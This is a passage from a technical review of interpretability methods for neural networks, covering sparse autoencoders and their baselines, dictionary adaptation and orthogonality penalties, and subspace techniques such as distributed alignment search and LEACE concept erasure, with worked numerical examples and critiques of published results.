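Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person has to combine "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk", using two words where "tree" would do. Sparsity is thus the kind of assumption that the impossibility theorem requires.

The theory predicts that small dictionaries find the most common features and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in all five larger dictionaries, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. The overlap was usually 0% and never above 15% for principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance. Some broad features disappeared as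 dictionaries grew but returned in the largest ones, so absorption and splitting may partly be problems of medium-sized dictionaries.

These results suggest that the features are not accidents of training. However, the tests did not cover the hidden states of models that generate text, and a feature can recur in every dictionary but have little influence on the output.

### Random dictionaries that score well

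Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores distinguish a trained dictionary from a largely random one. They began with artificial 100-dimensional vectors, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known features, and gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered only 43% of the features and the other three designs 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. This agrees with the prediction of Peng and colleagues that common features come first, and it is a problem for anyone looking for a rare and dangerous concept. Rarity isn't the only obstacle, since the other three designs recovered almost no features even when all features were equally common, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. Top-k recovered 99.9%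 of the features in that case.

For Gemma 2 2B, where nobody knows the true features, they compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped versions. In one, the dictionary consists of random directions that never change. In another, each entry can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder weights are random and fixed. These are the results for one design with about 160 active entries:

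| | Fully trained | Nearly frozen dictionary | Frozen dictionary | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Detecting a concept with one entry | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Detecting a concept with five entries | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The nearly frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

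Some baselines score close to the trained autoencoder, but none matches it on every measure. The paper's headline comparison uses the frozen dictionary for detection (0.69, against 0.72 for the trained autoencoder) and the nearly frozen one for editing (0.73 against 0.72). The frozen dictionary is much worse at editing, and the nearly frozen one is worse at detection. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for detection with one entry, and 20 of 30 for editing.

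Noise also hides some of the difference. Chanin estimated that two single scores for detection with one entry must differ by 0.035 to be distinguishable, but the gap between the trained and frozen dictionaries is only 0.029. With five entries, the gap is 0.052, which exceeds the threshold of 0.012. Chanin measured these thresholds on a different autoencoder, so they are only a rough guide. Two other popular benchmark scores fell as autoencoders trained. The most reliable test in Chanin's audit was a version of concept detection that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

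Entries in the nearly frozen dictionary can also easily become partly aligned with real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is a direction perpendicular to r. If f is a real feature, the entry has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. This alignment is only partial, and Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an entry has practically no chance of aligning closely with an arbitrary feature. But the encoder is unconstrained, so it can learn precisely when the feature is present. A good description of when an entry is active is therefore weak evidence that its direction is right. Having the right direction matters more for steering than for monitoring.

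Stability across seeds is a stricter check than interpretability. In the GPT-2 study, a far smaller share of features was stable when the autoencoders were trained on an untrained copy of the model instead of the trained one, but the features could still get high interpretability scores. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders, and suggest that a new design should have to beat their baselines by a clear margin.

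### Searching for concepts nobody has named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results mostly concern tasks where the concept is known in advance. Sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than simpler methods on these tasks, but they are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as a property that biases a model's outputs or predicts a patient's health.

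This use remains fairly sound despite the criticism. A feature found in such a search is a hypothesis that researchers can test directly by collecting labels, even if another seed would have produced a different dictionary. But dictionaries miss many rare features, so failing to find one for deception is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Adapting the model to a fixed dictionary

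Inserting an autoencoder into the model, so that later layers receive its reconstruction ĥ instead of h, makes predictions worse because those layers never trained on such approximations. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) keeps the autoencoder fixed and adapts the model to it.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 2,304 × 2,304 matrix, a rank-2 adapter has 9,216 trainable numbers instead of 5.3 million. Training the adapters on 15 million tokens closed between 30% and 55% of the gap in loss caused by inserting the autoencoder. If the insertion had raised the loss from 2.50 to 2.70, for example, adaptation would bring it down to between 2.59 and 2.64. The adapters were still improving when training stopped. Larger models gained more, perhaps because they started with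 a larger gap.

The alternative is to adjust the autoencoder, which has the advantage that the dictionary still describes the original model. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) compares a full fine-tune of the autoencoder with small adapters on its weights. The full fine-tune worked better, but a rank-2 adapter captured more than half of the gain, so much of the reconstruction error seems to have a simple cause.

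### Pushing dictionary entries apart

Adapting the model also makes it possible to impose a dictionary with properties the original lacked. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, wanted entries that overlap as little as possible, so that changing one feature would disturb the others less. They trained the autoencoder on

‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖ + λ × the sum over all pairs j < k of (f_j · f_k)²

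where f_j is the direction of entry j. Their measure of overlap is the mean coherence μ, the average of (f_j · f_k)² over all pairs of different entries. In the earlier example of three arrows at 120 degrees, every dot product is −0.5, so μ is 0.25 and the sum in the penalty is 0.75.

They also derived a bound on the side effects of an edit. It compares the model's output after raising one feature by δ with the output it would give if it could read every feature without interference. Averaged over the d features, the expected squared difference between the two sets of probabilities is at most

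½‖A‖² × [interference already present + δ²(d − 1)μ]

where A is the matrix that turns feature strengths into output scores, and ‖A‖ is the most it can stretch a vector. For the three arrows, (d − 1)μ is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. This is the sum of the squared side effects of raising one feature by 1.

The bound explains why less overlap should help, but it can't guarantee small side effects in a real dictionary. With 65,536 entries in 2,304 dimensions, μ is at least 0.00042, so (d − 1)μ is at least 27. The theory also assumes that each feature is read with a plain dot product, but the top-k rule would remove most of the small disturbances.

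Low coherence doesn't show that features are good either, because random directions have it too. In 2,304 dimensions, their average μ is 1/2,304, or 0.00043, which is almost the minimum. The penalty can therefore make a trained dictionary only slightly more orthogonal than a random one.

Low overlap could in principle make the description of each hidden state unique. Miller and colleagues restate a classical result that guarantees this for K active entries if

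K < ½(1 + 1/μ_max)

where μ_max is the largest overlap between any two entries, ignoring sign. For K = 20, no pair may overlap by more than about 0.026. The lowest possible value for this dictionary is 0.020, and the penalty targets the total overlap and not the largest one, so the guarantee is probably out of reach.

### Swapping names in arithmetic problems

Miller and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and an existing autoencoder with 65,536 dictionary entries, placed after layer 13, with K = 20. They first fine-tuned the autoencoder on mathematics problems with the penalty. A dictionary of this size has 2.1 billion pairs of entries, so they computed the penalty on 1,024 random entries at each step. They then froze the dictionary and adapted the model's attention matrices and the rest of the autoencoder with LoRA. The two stages took about 24 hours on four GPUs.

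Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, did not differ significantly between the penalised models and one trained with λ = 0. But all of these models contain an autoencoder, so the comparison doesn't show how much the autoencoder itself lowers accuracy.

The intervention test used 12 entries for male first names and 30 problems about men or boys. Whenever the entry for the original name became active, the intervention set it to zero and set the entry for another name to 200. Testing every combination gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Arithmetic accuracy stayed about the same. Another intervention replaced the entry for "Mike" with one that responds to aquariums, and the model solved the problem correctly with Aquaman as the main character.

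The evidence that side effects shrank is weaker. One measure is the share of the original answer that remains, in the same order, in the edited answer.

| Penalty weight λ | Share of the original answer kept | Shift in the features used (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty improved on using no penalty, but the two weaker ones made both measures worse. Miller and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each value of λ, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs. The task is also a lenient test, because a character's name doesn't affect the answer. Changing a quantity or an operation would test more directly whether an edit leaves the rest of the reasoning intact.

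The penalty didn't make the features easier or harder to interpret. Given a feature's description and five passages, a language model picked the matching passage 37–47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the differences between penalties were not significant.

### When overlap carries information

Making features orthogonal may also discard useful structure, such as the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in the word experiments of Prieto and colleagues. Suppose two features always have the same strength f, and a network stores both in one dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. The stored value is 1.41f, and multiplying it by 0.71 gives f for either feature. Both readouts are correct, although half of each comes from the other feature. Storing the features in orthogonal directions would require a second dimension.

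Prieto and colleagues show that such arrangements also need smaller weights, so weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, encourages them. In their networks, words formed clear clusters by meaning with only 200 hidden dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. Training for large language models usually includes weight decay too, so some of the overlap in their hidden states is probably useful.

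First names are a favourable case for Miller and colleagues, because one name usually takes the place of another and any overlap between them interferes with swapping them. School arithmetic also depends little on the associations that overlap might support. A fairer test of the objection would measure how well the penalised model predicts ordinary text full of related words. A penalty that exempted pairs of features that often occur together might keep most of the benefit, but neither team tried one.

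### Training the model and autoencoder together

Instead of adapting a finished model, developers can train it from the start to be easy to decompose. In a set of experiments called SAE regularization, researchers trained a tiny GPT-2 on Shakespeare, one character at a time. It had four layers and 64-dimensional hidden states. They placed autoencoders before the first layer and after every layer and minimised

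prediction loss + average over the five autoencoders of (λ × reconstruction loss / size of the hidden states + sparsity penalty)

Dividing the reconstruction loss by the size of the hidden states stops the model from lowering the loss just by shrinking those states.

The researchers then discarded these autoencoders and trained new ones on the finished model to test whether the model itself had changed. They also trained autoencoders on ordinary models and compared ten pairs of regularised and ordinary models. With about 50 active entries, replacing hidden states with their reconstructions generally harmed prediction less in the regularised models. This advantage was reliable at most layers, but the regularised model sometimes did worse at the third. Replacing the hidden states at every layer at once also did less harm in the regularised models.

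The regularised models predicted slightly better than the ordinary ones. This probably wouldn't carry over to large models, because a small network trained repeatedly on Shakespeare overfits, and almost any regulariser can help with that. Regularisation coefficients that are too large harm prediction. Training an autoencoder at every layer alongside the model adds a lot of computation, and the researchers expect this to be impractical unless decomposing the model is the main goal.

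It is also unclear whether the models became easier to understand. A network could make its hidden states easier to reconstruct by merging several concepts into one direction, which would improve the measured scores but make each dictionary entry less specific. The researchers saw no sign of this, but they didn't test for it systematically.

### Replacing weak entries with named concepts

None of these methods ensures that the dictionary contains a concept someone needs. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2026) adds missing concepts to a finished dictionary. It does this for image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into vectors for other models to use.

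Each of the 65,536 entries of an autoencoder received two scores. The interpretability score measures how well the entry's activity matches the concept that fits it best from a list, and that concept becomes the entry's name. To measure steerability, the entry is set to a high value while LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describes a blank white picture in one word. The steerability score is the similarity between that word and the entry's name.

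Of the dictionary's entries, 38.7% were above average on interpretability, 43.9% on steerability and 18.8% on both. These cut-offs are just averages, so entries below them may still be useful. If the two properties were unrelated, we would expect 17% to pass both, so an entry's interpretability is a poor guide to whether it can steer the model. The dictionary also lacked 27–45% of the concepts on two lists made for ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on.

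Their method keeps the 30,000 entries with the highest combined scores and adds new entries for the missing concepts. The new entries have three objectives:

- They have to restore the reconstruction quality lost by deleting the other entries.
- Their scores have to match those of CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture fits a phrase, so nobody has to label images by hand.
- When the encoder reads the reconstructed vector, it has to find the same concepts again. This trains the new directions to have a visible effect.

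Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across three models. The steerability figure seems wrong. For one model, the two steering scores rose by 7.3% and 6.8%, but the paper gives the average as 14.0%, which is about their sum. With the correct average, the overall steerability gain is 12.2%. Gains for individual models range from 27.5% for one version of LLaVA to 2.1% for an image generator.

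The scores for each group of entries show where the gains come from:

| Entries (first LLaVA model) | Interpretability | Steerability, other entries at zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dictionary | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted entries | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept entries | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New concept entries | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Final dictionary | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

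Nearly all of the improvement comes from deleting the lowest-scoring entries, which raises the average without improving any remaining entry. The new entries are useful mainly because they cover concepts the dictionary lacked. They have the best interpretability of any group and are more steerable than the original average, though they slightly lower the average steerability reached after the deletions. The approach is untested here on the hidden states of a language model, where it would need a substitute for CLIP to label concepts in text.

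## Separating and erasing subspaces after training

A sparse autoencoder breaks hidden states into single directions, but some concepts fill several dimensions. Other methods divide a trained model's hidden space into subspaces (blocks of dimensions) without changing its weights. Neighbour distance minimisation looks for these subspaces without labels, distributed alignment search learns them by swapping parts of hidden states between inputs, and LEACE uses labels to erase a concept.

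### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), each day is about 51 degrees further round. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone doesn't distinguish them. Removing the first coordinate doesn't erase the day, because the second is different for each of the seven days.

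A concept can fill a plane without being a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or parts that never occur together, like dog breeds that each have their own direction. They found the circle by grouping similar entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. It scored as hard to split on softened tests for both kinds of reducibility, so it is probably a single two-dimensional feature.

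To see whether models use the circle, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. The researchers then moved the hidden state for the day to another point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state.

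The circle seems to represent seven separate days rather than continuous time, though. Engels and colleagues had seen "very late on Monday" shift towards Tuesday, which suggested continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B and found that clock times moved a day by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving a day along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, whereas an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Swapping one day for another is therefore a sensible edit, but a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday may not represent anything in the model.

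### Finding blocks without labels

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, assume that many features come in groups of which only one member can be active. The previous token can't be both "the" and "under", for example. If each group has its own block, the hidden states should form tight clusters or lines within each block. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, looks for such blocks as follows:

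1. Multiply every hidden state by a matrix R that can only rotate and reflect.
2. Cut the rotated vector into blocks of equal size. For GPT-2, each has 32 dimensions.
3. Within each block, find every hidden state's nearest neighbour among the other hidden states. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
4. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by their combined number of dimensions. Merge pairs above a threshold and continue training until none remain.

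Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 1 for legal texts and −1 for others, and the second entry does the same for French. The four possible states are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If each entry is a block, every state has the same value in that block as another state, so all nearest-neighbour distances are zero. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each block contains the values 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The average nearest-neighbour distance is then 0.71, so the method selects the original axes over the rotated ones.

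R can't reduce the distances by shrinking the vectors, because rotations preserve length. Neighbour distance is also a rough measure of entropy, or how unpredictable the values in a block are. A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole vector unchanged, so lowering the entropy of the blocks makes them less dependent on each other. Some dependence will remain if a feature needs several dimensions. The two coordinates of the weekday circle, for instance, share a lot of information, and step 4 should merge them.

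The method relies on the data having this kind of structure and couldn't prefer any rotation if the hidden states followed an isotropic Gaussian.

### Tests on GPT-2 and larger models

Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 Small finds the answer. In one, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

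They replaced one block at a time with its value from an input that differed in a single piece of information, such as the starting year. If one block holds that information, replacing it should produce nearly all of the effect. When the values came from a prompt about 1701, replacing one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of valid answers by 30 percentage points, while replacing any of the other twelve blocks lowered it by at most 5 points.

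Huang and Hahn summarised each test with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if a single block has all the effect. The average over five tests was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for blocks built from sparse autoencoder features, 0.38 for the better of two versions of principal component analysis and 0.21 for a random rotation. The 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because they chose the best of 24 settings using these same tests. The median setting still scored 0.63, higher than the best autoencoder-based division.

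They also read the texts that produced similar values in each block. After the fifth layer, separate blocks tracked the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Five blocks covered the few most recent tokens in slightly different ways, and two of the eleven had no clear meaning.

For larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts in which the context contradicts a fact the model has learned. A prompt might state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for the field of Planck's prize. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the answer from the context about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn then replaced one 256-dimensional block with the same block from a version of the prompt that used an invented name, about which the model had learned nothing. With this change, the model always gave the answer from the context. Another block, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the context.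 They found similarly specialised blocks in Gemma 2 2B, whereas blocks from simpler methods tended to affect the use of both the context and learned facts.

These results are promising, but they cover only one layer in each of the two larger models. Nobody has mapped how these models resolve the conflict, so a block might hold a signal that helps retrieve the fact, such as "this name has appeared before", rather than the fact itself.

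### Learning a block from swaps

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a guess about the steps a model goes through. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) write this guess as a small program and look for a subspace that behaves like one of its variables. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy the subspace's values from the source run into the base run, and compare the network's output with the program's output after the same swap of that variable. Training adjusts only the rotation that defines the subspace.

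They illustrate the idea with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The base input (0, 1) gives neuron values of (−0.34, 0.94) and an output of −1.20. The source input (1, 1) gives neuron values of (0.60, 1.28) and an output of 0.08.

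Copying the first input from the source should turn the base into (1, 1) and the answer into "true". But copying neuron 1 gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which is still "false", because neuron 1 holds only part of the first input. Undoing 10 degrees of the rotation before the swap and restoring them afterwards raises the output to −0.06. Undoing all 20 degrees makes the coordinates equal to the inputs, so the swap produces (0.60, 1.28) and the correct answer. Gradient descent can find this angle because the loss falls as the output approaches the correct side of zero.

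In a larger network that classified whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, the best learned blocks gave the right answer for all swaps, compared with 60% for the best groups of neurons found by exhaustive search. However, these figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

A block can score perfectly and still be mislabelled. In a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implies another, a block seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second search split the block almost perfectly into two parts that recorded the two words.

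The original method also requires the researcher to choose the size of each block. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) made the size learnable and applied the method to Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA.

### Effects the model doesn't normally produce

A flexible search may find a block that changes the answer through a route the model doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues saw a hint of this when they ran DAS on untrained networks. DAS did no better than guessing in small networks, but it beat guessing in networks with far more neurons than inputs.

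Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of a hidden state records a concept, but later layers read only the second entry, which is always zero. The base is (−1, 0), the source is (1, 0), and DAS has learned the direction (0.71, 0.71). The swap adds 1.41 times this direction to the base, which gives (0, 1). The second entry is no longer zero, so the output changes. It looks as if the model uses the concept, although replacing the whole hidden state with the source would have had no effect.

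They suggest repeating the swap without the part of the direction that later layers ignore. In the example, this leaves only the second entry, which is zero in both inputs, so the effect disappears. If the model really uses the block, the effect should largely survive. Other researchers, including Wu, dispute that a dormant route explains one of the published cases.

Huang and Hahn argue that their own blocks are less vulnerable because the blocks aren't chosen for their effect on the output. In this example, the misleading direction and the one perpendicular to it also share all their information, so neighbour distance minimisation would avoid separating them. This is a good defence of their method but not of DAS, which selects blocks by their effect.

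Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examine how much the training objective contributes in *Whose Effect Is It?*. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as replacing the whole hidden state, even though the block it replaces is only part of that state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

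This can also happen in the network with two neurons. If we undo 32.5 degrees instead of 20, the swap raises the output by 1.35, while replacing both neurons raises it by only 1.28, because the perpendicular part contributes −0.07. Training on this pair of inputs alone would favour the wrong angle, because the usual loss keeps rewarding a larger output. Pairs that also differ in the second input would correct the error. With (1, 0) as the source, for example, the output at 32.5 degrees is −0.15 when it should be positive. The tasks of Tanyel and Ayvaz don't correct the error this way, because the desired answer is always the source's own.

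In Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS changed the predicted sentiment of film reviews three times as much as replacing the whole hidden state just before the output layer. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of a full replacement, and the same happened across 14 models. A large effect is therefore weak evidence that DAS has found the right block. Researchers should report the effect of DAS alongside that of replacing the whole hidden state.

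### Erasing a concept with labels

Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe. Each round can also remove useful information. In 20 rounds of erasing part-of-speech information from BERT, INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, yet a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

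*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition that makes the repetition unnecessary. If and only if every class has the same mean hidden state, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for all convex losses, including cross-entropy, which is normally used to train classifiers.

With a convex loss, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if all the class means are equal. A linear classifier's average output over a class is its output at the class mean, and by convexity its average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average output. If the means are equal, this output is the same for every class, so guessing it every time does at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, if the means differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the loss.

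Erasing the concept therefore only requires making the class means equal. For a concept that is either present or absent, LEACE subtracts from each hidden state x a multiple of the difference δ between the two means:

x' = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Among all linear edits that equalise the means, with or without a constant shift, this one moves the hidden states least on average.

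Suppose there are two legal texts, at (2, 1) and (0, −1), and two others, at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ is (2, 0) and μ is zero. Simply suppressing the first coordinate would make the means equal, at an average squared change of 2. But the two coordinates tend to rise together, so the second predicts part of the first. The formula uses this and turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂):

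| Text | Before | After suppression | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Legal | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Other | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Other | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

LEACE also makes the means equal, but its average squared change is only 1. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that LEACE reduces to suppression along δ when the data are centred and uncorrelated, with equal variances.

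LEACE erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer by removing 17 dimensions, whereas INLP removed 360. Erasure affected predictions most at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE. Some of the apparent importance of layer 6 therefore probably came from other information that INLP destroyed.

Belrose and colleagues then erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger language models. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, because each edit changes the inputs to later layers. The results are in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

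| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL, an earlier method | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The models clearly depend on something that LEACE removes. But the edited Pythia model predicted worse than a table of token frequencies, so the edits must have disrupted more than its use of parts of speech. The random control is also weak, as it is for single directions.

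### What a linear guarantee leaves out

Classes with equal means can still be distributed differently. Suppose legal texts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and other texts are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of zero, so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every legal text and −1 for every other text. A small nonlinear network can compute this product, and so can the later layers of a transformer, so the model may still be able to use a concept that LEACE was meant to hide from it.

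*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even linear scores can still be informative, because the guarantee concerns the average loss and not how well a score ranks examples. If one class has the values 1, 1 and −2 and the other has −1, −1 and 2, both means are zero, but a cut-off at zero classifies four of the six correctly. The paper also distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each category of a task. Suppose a value is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers in all four groups. Men and women then have the same mean, but anyone who knows a person's profession can infer their gender from the value.

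Something like this may have affected a test in which a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's vectors for short biographies. Erasing gender from the vectors lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the altered vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

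A new linear probe is a poor test of LEACE, because LEACE is designed to make linear probes fail. Nonlinear probes are a better test, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that they can still recover concepts after linear erasure. Removing the nonlinear information as well is much harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this largely an open problem, and Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can do it in general without serious damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the hidden states could contain the concept in encrypted form.

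In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) erase a concept gradually and measure how much useful information is lost along the way. Their method preserved more than earlier methods, and it worked better on the hidden states of more capable models, where concepts were better separated. If this pattern holds generally, training that separates concepts would also make them easier to erase later.

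### Choosing between the methods

| | Neighbour distance minimisation | Distributed alignment search | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | None | The correct output for each swap | The concept's label for each hidden state |
| Guarantee | None, and training can stop at a poor division | None beyond the swaps tested | No linear classifier beats a constant guess on the data used for fitting, measured by convex loss |
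| Damage to other behaviour | None from dividing the space; swaps may cause some | None from the search; swaps can activate unused routes | Small for gender in BERT, large for parts of speech at every layer |
| Scale reached | One layer of models with about 2 billion parameters | Alpaca | Every layer of a model with 30 billion parameters |

Neighbour distance minimisation is the natural choice when nobody knows which variables to look for. DAS suits testing a specific hypothesis about how a model reaches its answer, and LEACE suits removing a known concept. The results in the damage row aren't enough to rank the methods, because the experiments used different concepts and models. A fairer comparison would use all three to find the same concept at one layer of one model, replace the activations in each resulting subspace with their average, and measure the change in the target behaviour and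 the loss on ordinary text.
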